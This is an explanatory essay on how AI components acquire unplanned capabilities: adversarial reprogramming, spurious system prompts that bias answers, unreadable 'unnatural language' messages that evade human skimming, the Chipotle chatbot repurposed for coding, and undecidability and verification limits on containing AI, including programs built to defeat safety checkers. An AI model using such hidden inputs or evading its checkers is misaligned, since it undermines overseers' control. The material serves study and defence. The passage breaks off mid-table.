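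In many products, this dispute makes no difference. A coding assistant may summarise its conversation, which on its own would limit it to regular languages, but it can also save files and run programs. Those tools make the whole system Turing-complete whatever the model can do. The model lets users program the system by describing a task in English, which it turns into code. The tools also give the system authority to change things outside the conversation.

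Engineers can therefore change what a system can compute without retraining the model. If they removed the assistant's access to files and programs, leaving only summaries, it would be a finite-state machine again. It could still write most of the programs it wrote before, but someone else would have to run them.

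## Trained networks put to tasks nobody specified

The universality proofs show what a language model could compute inside a suitable loop, but they are little guide to how networks behave in ordinary use. Since 2018, researchers have tested such networks more directly by looking for inputs that make a trained network do a different task without changing its parameters.

### Image classifiers that count squares

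In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018), Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein set out to make six image-classification networks count white squares. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to give each picture one of 1,000 labels, such as "ostrich" or "white shark".

Each test image was 36 pixels wide and contained one to ten squares. The researchers put it in the middle of a picture 299 pixels wide and filled the space around it with a coloured pattern. They also assigned the first ten ImageNet labels to the numbers 1 to 10, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.

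To find the pattern, they gave the network many examples with known answers and repeatedly adjusted the frame's colours to make the right labels more probable. Developers train networks in much the same way, but they adjust the network instead of the picture. Finding the pattern this way requires access to the network's internal settings. The finished frame, which the researchers called an adversarial program, is the same for every image.

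They made other frames for recognising handwritten digits and for sorting small colour photographs into ten classes. Guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time on each task.

| Network | Counting squares | Digits | Small photographs | Scrambled digits | Digits, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.9% | 97.5% | 69.1% | 97.1% | 45.4% |
| Inception V4 | 99.99% | 96.5% | 66.8% | 97.2% | 18.6% |
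| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.9% | 97.4% | 67.2% | 96.8% | 11.4% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 62.1% | 96.9% | 10.3% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.4% | 96.6% | 63.0% | 96.8% | 17.6% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.7% | 95.0% | 58.6% | 97.2% | 93.3% |

The frame for the counting task has about 264,000 adjustable numbers, compared with about 16,000 in the codebook that made untrained networks follow a universal machine's rules. The frame could hold a lot of information about the task, but it doesn't change with the image, and the translation of the answers is a list of ten words. Only the network combines the frame with the squares, so it must be doing the counting.

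This works only because the network is nonlinear. Suppose a linear model's score for some label is 2*a* + 3*b*, where *a* is a pixel in the test image and *b* is a pixel in the frame. Raising *a* by 1 raises the score by 2, whatever *b* is. The frame can push every answer towards one label, but it can't change how the image affects the scores. In a network with many nonlinear layers, *b* can change the effect of *a*.

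The new task doesn't have to resemble the old one. Elsayed and colleagues scrambled the pixels of the digits so that they no longer looked like anything in a photograph, and accuracy stayed at about 97 percent. Adversarial training, a common defence against doctored images, did not make Inception V3 any harder to reprogram. The researchers could also hide the frame and the digit as faint changes to an ordinary photograph, though this lowered accuracy somewhat.

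A classifier that chooses among 1,000 labels returns at most about 10 bits of information per call, so a caller would need at least 803 calls to get 1,000 bytes of results. A single call also contains no loop, so these classifiers aren't Turing-complete. Elsayed and colleagues speculated that an attacker could do more with recurrent networks, which process their input step by step. The attacker would only have to find inputs for a few simple operations, such as adding 1 to a counter, and could then combine them into larger programs. Lewandowski and colleagues' prompt for Llama 4 later did something similar.

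### Why untrained networks did badly

Elsayed and colleagues concluded from the last column of the table that a network's original training matters. This surprised them because random networks have a rich structure that a program might exploit. One possible explanation they suggested was that the random settings were badly scaled.

Englert and Lazić (2022) found in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* that this was probably a large part of the explanation. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has recorded nothing, so by default these layers have no effect. They passed 50 images of random noise through each untrained network so the layers had averages to record, then froze everything. They also tried blending a faint copy of the digit into the pattern, which worked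 better than using the pattern as a frame around the digit.

The six untrained networks recognised between 72.0 and 91.8 percent of the digits when the digits were at about 5 percent strength. Inception V3 reached 90.2 percent, twice its 2018 score. This is consistent with the codebook experiment, which also used random networks.

Training can even make a network harder to reprogram. Englert and Lazić proved that if a small two-layer network trains for long enough on certain neatly separated data, then for some new tasks no program does better than guessing. This is the only result here in which training removes an unplanned capability, and it is narrow. The proof assumes that the mapping from the network's outputs to the new task's answers is fixed in advance, so someone who can swap the two labels after seeing the task may escape the limit. They left it to others to test whether long training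 has this effect in practice.

### Reprogramming across kinds of data

Words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts as colours can. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) therefore describes a program that replaces the words of the new task with words from the classifier's vocabulary. One version needed no access to the classifier's parameters and learned by trial and error from whether the classifier's answers were right.

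Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming*, then made image classifiers sort text and DNA. Their program gives each word, or each letter of DNA, its own small patch of colour and lays the patches out in order like tiles. The classifier labels the resulting mosaic, and a fixed table assigns ten ImageNet labels to each possible answer. The results for one of the four classifiers, ResNet-50, include:

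| New task | Trained ResNet-50 | Untrained ResNet-50 | Best network built for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 topics | 89.9% | 82.4% | 92.1% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 topics | 96.3% | 30.1% | 98.1% |
| Gene boundaries in DNA, 3 classes | 94.5% | 48.6% | 93.3% |
| DNA that wraps around a protein, 2 classes | 78.2% | 73.0% | 86.8% |

The DNA results are more impressive than the text results. With a separate patch for every word, the program can mark which words point to which topic, and simple word counting already gets 97 percent on the encyclopedia entries. On film reviews, an untrained network gave the best result. But DNA has only four letters, so the patches can hold very little. Counting single letters gets only 51 percent on the gene boundaries, so the classifier itself has to respond to the order of the letters.

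Neekhara and colleagues also showed how much the limit of 10 bits depends on what a service returns. They used only three ImageNet labels, which could separate at most three topics if the classifier returned only its top choice. They sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 topics with 96 percent accuracy by using the probabilities the classifier gave to those three labels.

*On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (Ye, Chen and Liu, 2026) shows what limits the method when callers see only the top label. If two inputs that need different answers always get the same label, no translation of the labels can separate them. More training examples don't help, because the labels lack the information needed to tell the inputs apart. Even when the labels preserve that information, a translation that is too restricted may be unable to use it.

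Ye and colleagues tested this with two small networks that recognise upright digits. The new task was to tell whether a digit turned on its side was odd or even. When the program could rotate the picture and translate each label freely, the networks were wrong less than 1 percent of the time, even with only 50 training examples. Without the rotation, the two networks were wrong 40 and 35 percent of the time. This is a mild form of reprogramming, because once the picture is upright, the network does its original job and the translation turns "7" into "odd".

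By 2026 reprogramming was mainly a way to adapt existing models with few resources, as in *You Only Reprogram Once* (2026). When a model is available only as an online service, developers often have to find the program from the model's answers alone, according to *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026). This can take many calls to the service. A newer method makes one pass through the service to prepare a local model, then reprograms that model instead.

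The survey *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (2025) treats all these methods and prompting a language model as one technique, so even asking a chatbot for a poem would count as reprogramming it. In each case, someone changes the input to a frozen model and, if necessary, translates its output.

### Prompts unrelated to the task

Developers train language models to follow instructions, so the more revealing experiments use text that a person wouldn't recognise as an instruction for the task.

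In *Spurious Prompts* (May 2026), Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues searched for system prompts unrelated to the questions a model was about to answer. A language model wrote 24 candidates about things like tone, ritual or persona. A filter rejected any that used words connected with the task, such as "number" or "calculate" for mathematics. The researchers tried the rest on practice questions, had the language model write variations on the best five, and repeated this for three rounds.

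The tests covered four models and seven sets of questions. With the largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, spurious prompts averaged 73.2 percent accuracy, compared with 68.0 percent for a tool that writes prompts for each task and 60.1 percent for the best general-purpose prompt, which tells the model to break a problem into simpler parts. With the three smaller models, spurious prompts roughly matched the best alternative.

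These gains may come more from the format of the answers than from better reasoning. OLMo-3-7B scored 89.7 percent on school mathematics problems with a prompt found using such problems, but only 14.2 percent with one found using multiple-choice medical questions, probably because the medical prompt encouraged it to reply with a letter. The main comparison also didn't test the models without a prompt, so some of the standard prompts may have been lowering their scores.

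Batorski and colleagues then looked for prompts that would push the models towards particular answers, and compared these prompts with direct commands such as "Always pick the first answer". The table shows how often the models gave the desired kind of answer.

| Desired answer | Model and questions | Direct command | Spurious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | Qwen3.5-27B, graduate-level science | 92.2% | 99.7% |
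| First option | OLMo-3-7B, school science | 24.4% | 73.7% |
| A wrong option | OLMo-3-7B, school science | 86.6% | 46.4% |
| An even number | Qwen3.5-27B, school mathematics | 89.5% | 68.9% |
| A prime number | Qwen3.5-27B, school mathematics | 65.7% | 15.4% |
| A number below 10 | Qwen3.5-27B, school mathematics | 78.0% | 18.3% |

The prompts that favoured the first option were somewhat related to their purpose, because the researchers had asked for themes of primacy. The prompts' meaning seems to have mattered, since Qwen3.5-27B chose the first option only 56.7 percent of the time on the science questions when the researchers used gibberish instead. But gibberish raised accuracy on the same questions as well as readable text did.

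Most of the prompts worked poorly on other models and other kinds of question, and no model tested had more than 27 billion parameters. The experiments show that irrelevant text can change what a small or medium-sized model does, sometimes drastically, but not that someone can use it to produce any behaviour they choose.

Text can also carry a message that people can't easily read. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, used two small models to turn ordinary sentences into strings of stray symbols, word fragments and bits of code, then asked other models questions about the content. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 88 percent of questions about invented facts, compared with 98 percent with the original sentences. On simple mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 95 to 53 percent. Duan and colleagues found that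 models ignore the noise and infer the meaning from the relevant words that remain. A person skimming the input for suspicious instructions could easily miss one written this way.

More generally, language models do not reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the data they should only process.

### The burrito chatbot that wrote Python

The restaurant chain Chipotle launched a chatbot called Pepper in 2020 to take orders. In March 2026 developers noticed that Pepper would also answer difficult programming questions and write new Python code, according to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* One developer, Maksim Soltan, worked out how to reach the chatbot from other software. Another, Rob Dezendorf, connected it to an open-source coding tool and named the result ChipotlAI Max.

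*This AI Coding Tool Runs on Burritos*, a post on a company blog, says that Chipotle at first dismissed the reports as "misinformation". Gizmodo doesn't mention a denial, but reports that Chipotle quickly changed its product so that outside software could no longer use the chatbot, Pepper, in this way. As described, the change restricted access to Pepper but didn't limit what the model behind it could write.

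A lawyer told Gizmodo that the episode involved no hacking or password-guessing and compared it to taking too many free samples of cheese. Chipotle might have had a claim under its terms of use, which restrict changes to its services except as needed for their "intended purpose". The company had an intended purpose for Pepper, which is much less precise than a specified function.

### Is a reprogrammed network a weird machine?

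Elsayed and colleagues wrote that a reprogrammed network can be seen as behaving like a weird machine, except that the attacker doesn't gain access to the host computer. They used the loose description from Bratus and colleagues in 2011. Under Dullien's stricter definition, a state is sane or weird only by comparison with an intended machine.

Developers don't write down an intended machine for a trained network. They collect examples and adjust the network until it handles most of them correctly. The examples for an ImageNet classifier specify what it should do with a photograph of an ostrich, but not what it should do with three white squares in a frame of coloured noise. Whether the classifier is in a weird state when it receives the squares depends on what we treat as the specification.

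If we defined the intended machine as only the uses its developers had in mind, and called every other use weird, the weird category would be too broad to help find attacks. It would include counting squares, as most people would expect, but also giving the network a child's drawing or a photograph of something that isn't among the 1,000 labels. People make so many requests of general-purpose language models that no developer foresaw that a large share of ordinary use would be weird too.

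This reading also overlooks that weird machines keep state between inputs. In Dullien's linked-list server, a damaged cell stays damaged, and the attacker's later messages act on it. An image classifier keeps nothing from one picture to the next, so the attacker has to add the frame to every picture. A chatbot is a closer match, because earlier text stays in its context window and affects its later replies.

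We could instead treat the network itself as the specification, much as Paykin and colleagues treat a program's source code. The network's settings define a function that gives some output for every possible input, and a reprogrammed network still computes that function correctly. On this view, no use of the network is weird, however surprising. Weird states could arise only from faults, such as a flipped bit that changes one of the network's settings or a bug in the software that runs it.

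This reading fits Dullien's definition best and puts reprogramming in the same category as running Rule 110 in a spreadsheet. But it also makes every output correct by definition. A classifier that labels an ostrich as a shark is computing its function perfectly, so this specification cannot be used to check whether the network does its job.

A third possibility is to look for the weird machine in the product around the model. Programmers write that software, and they can specify which states it should have. Suppose a restaurant lets a model fill in order forms, and a customer talks it into ordering minus five burritos. The payment code, written for positive numbers, calculates a negative price and sends the customer money. The ordering system was never meant to hold an order for minus five burritos, so it is in a weird state, and the customer is programming it through the model.

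This reading is the most useful of the three for engineers because it draws the line between sane and weird states where someone can check it. Engineers can make the form reject negative numbers without knowing anything about the model's internal states. The second reading can still apply to the model itself, since a network that runs exactly as built can put the software around it into a weird state.

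Pepper's use for coding doesn't qualify even under the third reading. Nothing in Gizmodo's account suggests that the ordering system held an impossible order. The chatbot received and returned text, as it did for every customer, and only the subject was wrong. Chipotle could call that a violation only if it had a specification of what replies may say and a way to check whether a reply meets it.

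## Whether a component's behaviour can be checked against its specification

Some researchers argue that even with an exact specification, nobody could check that a sufficiently expressive AI system will always meet it. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) makes an influential version of this argument about a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any person. But the argument relies on the AI's ability to run any program, not on its intelligence, so it would apply to many ordinary agents too.

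### From the halting problem to harm

No checker can always tell whether a given program would harm people when run on a given input. Alfonseca and colleagues describe a program, HaltHarm, that takes the description of a Turing machine and an input for it. HaltHarm simulates the machine on that input and does something harmful if the simulation ends. The simulation affects nothing outside itself, so HaltHarm harms people exactly when the machine halts. A checker that always judged HaltHarm correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

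Applying this result to AI requires several assumptions. Harm must be defined precisely enough for a program to test for it. The AI must be able to simulate any Turing machine, its input (the state of the world) must be able to contain any program, and it must have at least one harmful action available. Containment must also be perfect, which means blocking the AI whenever it would do harm and letting it run whenever it would not. Without the second requirement, blocking every run would count as containment.

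The proof about HaltHarm is sound, but the argument extending it to an AI is weaker. HaltHarm does harm because it is written to do so when its simulation ends. An AI that can run any program and can also do harm need not connect the two. For example, a laptop wired to a door lock can simulate every Turing machine without ever opening the door, if nothing passes the simulation's result to the lock.

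If an agent obeys whatever it reads, someone could give it a program and tell it to open a door when the program finishes. No general method could predict, for every such request, whether the door will open.

### One method for every program, or a proof about one

The usual reply is that undecidability rules out a single method for all programs, but it may still be possible to prove a particular program safe. Roman Yampolskiy, who is pessimistic about containing powerful AI, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs".

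A problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can before halting. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size, and in 2016 about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the five-state machines with a computer-checked proof.

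Several recent papers overlook this difference. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) infers from Rice's theorem that guarantees of aligned behaviour in AI systems "can never be total". But a proof about one program can cover every input, as the proof for the seL4 kernel does within its model. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* concludes that any sufficiently powerful AI model will behave unpredictably. But the behaviour of a universal machine, which can run any program, is easy to predict when the program on its tape is simple.

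Some individual programs are hard or impossible to prove safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes one that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that any adequate system of proof cannot prove the safety of some safe AI systems.

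Developers can often avoid such cases by choosing a program they can prove safe. Alfonseca and colleagues reject this option. They argue that formal proofs work only for highly restricted programs, and that an AI restricted in this way couldn't help with problems such as epidemics and climate change. They may be right, but this is a prediction about usefulness that computability theory can't settle.

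Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, makes the more technical objection that Rice's theorem covers only the relation between a program's inputs and outputs. A machine might write a secret in its memory, where an observer could read it, and erase it before answering. Whether the machine keeps secrets then depends on how it computes, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply, and Fox concludes that containment might be decidable. The objection doesn't affect the HaltHarm argument, which doesn't use Rice's theorem. If the harmful action is publishing a secret, that argument shows that leaks are undecidable, as long as the simulation itself doesn't expose the secret. Fox also expects containment to turn out undecidable.

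### A gatekeeper for programs written by AI

Undecidability is harder to avoid when an AI writes programs and a gatekeeper decides which of them may run, because the gatekeeper doesn't choose what it receives. Pérez-Acle studies gatekeepers that rely on evidence a machine can check in finite time. If the rule is never to perform a forbidden action, these gatekeepers can confirm every violation but can't confirm that every safe program is safe, as with Turing's printing problem. For example, a program could search for a certificate of its own safety and perform the forbidden action if it found one. A reliable gatekeeper can never certify this program, because the program would find the certificate and violate the rule. The program is safe because there is no certificate for it to find.

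A rule that a program must eventually answer every request is even harder to check, because finite evidence can't always show whether the program follows the rule or breaks it. A program that answers one request may not answer the next, and an observer who is still waiting can't always tell whether the answer is slow or will never come.

A time limit makes these questions decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program in a sandbox for the whole period. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. A program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the checker would be wrong if it finished early enough for the program to do this within the time limit.

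Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that such cases rarely arise by chance and mainly come from programs designed to defeat the checker. This is little reassurance when the program is written by an attacker or by an AI trying to evade the checker. A checker can still be reliable if it rejects every program it can't verify, including safe ones, as Linux's eBPF verifier does.

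### Networks that always halt

A trained network is much more limited than an arbitrary program. It performs a fixed number of simple operations on each input of a given size, so it always halts. If the input size is bounded, a checker could in principle try every input, but there are usually too many to try in practice. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels takes up 24,576 bits, so there are about 10^7,398 possible images of that size.

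A component that always halts may still be impossible to check against its specification if its input can be any length. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied transformers that read a text and accept or reject it, as a spam filter does. These transformers always halt, but if texts can be any length and the network's numbers can gain digits as texts get longer, there is no general method for telling whether a given transformer accepts at least one text.

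Limiting the length of the text or fixing the number of digits makes the question decidable, but answering it can still take a huge amount of computation. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that with a fixed number of digits, the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the transformer. The same is true of checking whether two transformers accept the same texts, which a developer might want to know after an update.

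Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose that developers avoid undecidable cases by starting with a few parts proved to have some property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. For example, a network with finitely many layers halts because each layer does.

Their main construction for controlling what a network does is a filter. A second program, the judge, reads the network's input and output and decides whether the output is acceptable. If it isn't, the system returns a stock answer that the judge is known to accept. If the network and the judge always halt, every answer the system returns meets the judge's standard, however badly the network behaves. In a very simple case, if a network that should return a probability returns 1.3, the filter changes this to 1.

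This guarantee may not hold for an agent, because an agent calls the model in a loop that may never end and the judge checks only one output at a time. Melo and colleagues propose adding a step counter that eventually forces the agent into a final state. They say guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable too, but Sälzer and colleagues' result shows that this also requires a limit on the inputs.

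The proposal shows that a system can be built to always satisfy a given judge, despite undecidability. However, Melo and colleagues assume that somebody can supply the judge, which they call the main practical difficulty, and they report no experiments. Many useful properties, unlike halting, can also be lost when components are combined. For example, two replies that are harmless separately could each reveal half of a password, so a judge would have to consider them together.

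### What verification tools can prove

Neural-network verification tries to prove that every input in a specified set gives an output with a specified property. The most widely studied property is local robustness, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. An image classifier is locally robust around a particular photograph if changing each pixel by up to a certain amount never changes the label. Each proof covers only images close to that photograph.

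Most tools work out the range of values that each part of the network can produce. Suppose *x* and *y* can each be anything from −1 to 1, and the network computes *a* = *x* + *y*, then *b* = *x* − *y*, then *a* + *b*. A simple tool calculates that *a* and *b* each lie between −2 and 2, then adds those ranges to get −4 to 4 for the sum. But the sum equals 2*x*, so it lies between −2 and 2. Better tools track how *a* and *b* depend on *x* and *y*, and calculate the correct range.

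If the range is still too wide to settle the question, some tools split the problem into cases. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with 0. A tool can analyse positive and negative inputs to a unit separately, which narrows the ranges. A network with 300 such units has up to 2^300 combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Good tools eliminate huge numbers of them at once, but the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

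Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part that year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table shows some of the 2026 problems, not all of which the tools solved.

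| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | the class stays the same across a range of sentence representations |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | the advice is appropriate for given ranges of five measurements |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | the label survives changes of up to 1/255 of the brightness scale in every pixel |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | the label survives small changes to the image |
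| Image generators joined to a checking network | 500,000 to 68 million | the vehicle in the generated image appears at about the requested distance |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | the label survives changes to between one and all 150,528 input values |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest image generator has 68 million parameters but only five inputs, while the vision transformers have far fewer parameters but 3,072 inputs. In the main part of the competition, the winning tool proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,182.

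Even the best tools can fail to verify networks designed to be easy to verify. In one set of 60,000 problems, covering six networks trained with verification in mind, the best-performing tool failed to finish 2,994 within the limit of 1,000 seconds each. Such training can also lower accuracy. One of these networks labelled only 57 percent of its test images correctly, and the tool could prove robustness for only 35 percent.

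Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample, though the winner did so only once. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results.

Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split one tool's work between two graphics processors, which almost halved the memory each needed, but on deeper networks this method made the calculated ranges far too wide to be useful.

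Work on language models is at an earlier stage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests a method on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The method certified that the next token would stay the same under tiny changes to the numbers representing the text, but only for 20 of 50 samples at the reported radius. These certificates aren't strict proofs, because they depend on a safety margin that the researchers doubled after a smaller one let some false results through. Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model in the experiments with spurious prompts, has more than 200 times as many parameters as this version of GPT-2.

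### Tasks without a specification

A verification tool needs an exactly stated property to check. Engineers can write one for an aircraft system whose inputs are a few physical measurements. Nobody has an exact rule for which arrays of pixels show an ostrich, so researchers instead check that an image classifier's label stays the same when a known picture of an ostrich changes slightly.

The competition's sentence classifier shows how much harder this is with language. One of its two versions recognises when people ask a chatbot whether it is human. The researchers varied example questions by adding typing errors, changing words or rephrasing them. A separate language model turned each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. For each example, the researchers found the smallest box containing all its variations in this 30-dimensional space, and the tools had to prove that the classifier gave the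 right answer everywhere in the box.

The box is an exact specification, but it only approximates the intended one. Someone may ask the question in a way that falls outside every box, and a box may contain points that don't represent any way of asking it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

A company that wants a chatbot to answer only questions about refunds faces a larger version of this problem. It would have to decide whether a request for a spreadsheet formula to calculate a refund counts as a question about refunds, and what makes an explanation of the refund policy fair. Harm is no easier to define. Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether insulting people or lying to them harms them, and how likely harm must be before a machine should avoid an action. Alfonseca and colleagues and Melo and colleagues all assume that somebody has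 already answered such questions, which is the hardest part of many language tasks.

Developers can train another model on examples of good and bad replies and use it as the judge. This gives them an exact function to check against, but the judge's verdicts may differ from what the developers meant, and the developers have no exact specification for the judge either.

A property is undecidable if someone has defined it exactly but no method can check it in every case. It is intractable if a method exists but would take too long or need too much memory. If nobody has defined the property, there is nothing exact to check. Faster computers and better algorithms help only when the obstacle is time or memory.

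| Component | Undecidable? | Too costly to decide? | Not defined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier with inputs of fixed size | no | often, for large networks or large sets of images | yes for "recognises ostriches"; no for "keeps its label under small changes" |
| Language model with limits on its input and reply | no | yes, for most properties that must hold for every prompt | yes for most tasks; no for rules such as a maximum length |
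| Agent with memory that can grow without limit | yes, for many questions about what it will eventually do | often, even if developers limit its memory and running time | yes for most tasks; no for many rules about particular actions |

A company can enforce some rules without predicting what an agent will do. For example, its payment software can reject any refund larger than the price the customer paid, just as an order form can reject a negative quantity. The company has no comparable test for whether the agent explained the refund policy fairly.

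## The argument from these precedents to AI components

The history of accidental computers and weird machines suggests a pessimistic argument about confining AI to one job:

1. Useful systems easily become able to compute things nobody planned.
2. Their designers rarely notice, and outsiders do.
3. AI components are more expressive than spreadsheets, card games and image formats.
4. Whoever controls a component's input can reach that power.

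Therefore, nobody can hold a sufficiently expressive AI component to a specified function.

### Counting the failures as well as the successes

The evidence that useful systems easily become programmable comes mostly from catalogues of successes. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* claims that almost any sufficiently complex system may turn out to be Turing-complete "unless carefully engineered otherwise". A list of successes can't support "almost any" without a count of the systems examined. Suppose a catalogue has 40 entries. If people examined 50 systems to find them, the success rate was 80 percent, but if they examined 4,000, it was 1 percent. Nobody knows how many were examined, because people rarely publish failed attempts.

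The catalogue does include some limited or unresolved cases. Fonts have rules for replacing one character shape with another, and these rules resemble tag systems, but some font software may not let them repeat and other software limits how deep they can go. The standard Unix commands *find* and *mkdir* can together run Rule 110, but only up to a width fixed in advance. Nobody has settled whether bodies that move under gravity alone, without colliding, could carry out any computation. Gwern listed these cases because they looked promising, so they aren't a fair sample of failures either.

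The bias also runs in the other direction, because Gwern leaves out most configuration formats and scriptable games as too ordinary to be surprising.

A fair study would choose its systems before anyone knew which were universal, perhaps by drawing 200 at random from a public register of file formats. The researchers would have to decide in advance how much repetition a user may supply and how complicated the encoding may be. They would spend the same effort on each system and sort the results into proved universal, proved not universal, and unresolved. The unresolved group would probably be large, since even Langton's ant took 14 years to resolve. They should also record capabilities short of universality, because Dullien's linked-list server leaked its secret without any loops. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

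The existing evidence supports the narrower claim that systems combining storage, conditions, repetition and growing memory can easily become universal. The success rate hardly matters for language models, since their buyers already know that they can do many jobs. It matters more for the software around a model, such as the program that reads its output.

### Who notices

Manufacturers and standards bodies published none of the five discoveries about program files, document formats and processors. But designers who notice an unplanned computer before release can remove it, leaving outsiders nothing to find, as browser engineers did with one proposed CSS feature. They can also keep it and document it as an intended feature.

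Outsiders miss weaknesses too. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* points out that those behind Spectre existed for decades in processors that people were closely checking for security problems, and attributes the oversight to a collective blind spot.

Developers of language models know that their products have many abilities, and advertise them. A company that installs a model for one job, as Chipotle did, is more likely to overlook those abilities, but it can test for the problem. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a clinical research platform where a model should only answer questions about settings and documentation. A user might ask it for a diagnosis, and even a correct answer could break professional or legal rules. The framework therefore treats any advice beyond the feature's "declared functional scope" as a risk to test for.

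### Universality and stored skill

Strictly speaking, AI components are not more expressive than the earlier systems, because a game of *Magic* with unlimited tokens is already as expressive as any system can be. A language model that handles long texts only by summarising them is less expressive than that game.

People who call AI more expressive usually mean that a trained model can do many things without anyone supplying a program. A user can get a translation from a language model by typing "Translate this into French", whereas a game of *Magic* can translate a letter into French only if someone writes a translation program and encodes it as creature tokens. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) mentions a Google system that translated 12 language pairs using 278 million parameters. Doing the same job by the same method in *Magic* would require encoding all 278 million parameters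 in the game.

The four-word prompt contains almost none of the vocabulary or grammar that the task requires. Training put the rest in the model's parameters, so the prompt is more like the name of an installed program than like a program itself.

Lewandowski and colleagues divide computing into three ages and say that every general-purpose system has a directive, a processor and a memory. In the first age, before modern computers, a person followed instructions in a book and used paper as memory. In the second, which lasted about 80 years, people had to train for years to write exact steps for a machine. In the current age, they can make a request in ordinary language without specifying the steps.

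Lewandowski and colleagues reasonably treat this change as an improvement in programmability, but stored skill should be considered separately. A better manual would make the *Magic* machine easier to program without adding any knowledge of French to the game.

This difference makes the older cases misleading in two opposite ways. First, they suggest too much capability, because a universality proof shows that a system can perform every possible computation only if it has unlimited time and memory and makes no mistakes. A model that has one context window, one reply and an occasional error can't do that. Someone who reasoned from *Magic* might expect a model that sorts invoices to factor any 600-digit number, given the right input.

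These precedents also understate how easily people can use unplanned capabilities in AI components, because in most of them somebody had to supply the program. In the JBIG2 attack, NSO's developers had to build a 64-bit adder out of drawing commands before they could calculate a memory address. A language model's skills are ready to use, and people can use them without hostile intent, for example by asking a restaurant's chatbot for help with homework. Someone who reasoned from the JBIG2 attack would prepare for expert attackers and overlook ordinary customers.

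Stored skills are also harder to remove. Designers can take recursion out of a configuration language, which rules out every program that depends on it, but a model's developers can't remove its knowledge of French by deleting a line of code.

*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partial substitute. It defines a model's privilege as the internal computation that a request can reach, and adds a reversible control that reduces it. The control works on rank, which roughly measures how many independent patterns a layer of the network can pass on. Lowering a model's privilege shrinks the set of functions it can compute, whereas training it to refuse leaves the unwanted ability in place. The paper reports suppressing chosen abilities with limited damage to others, but the restricted model can still compute many functions besides the one a company wants.

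### Reaching a model's abilities through its input

Finding the input for a particular computation can be very hard. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible 20-token prompts, far too many to try. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that finding a prompt can be hard when it must be long and has little structure. Automated searches also work poorly on long prompts, and some need examples with known answers.

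When a model already does a task well, natural language removes most of this difficulty, because the user can just describe the result they want. The main obstacle is then the instructions that the deploying company gave the model.

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well such instructions work. They gave each model 21 jobs, such as helping bank customers or scheduling medical appointments. The instructions described what the model should do, what it must refuse and how to respond to off-topic requests, with examples. For each job in English, the researchers used 50 relevant questions and 3,351 unrelated factual exam questions. They also had another language model reword the exam questions to look relevant.

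The overall score is the harmonic mean of two numbers, the share of relevant questions the model accepted and its average refusal rate on the two kinds of off-topic question. This kind of average stays low if either number is low, so a model can't score well by refusing everything.

| Model | Accepted relevant questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused reworded off-topic questions | Overall score |
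|---|---|---|---|---|
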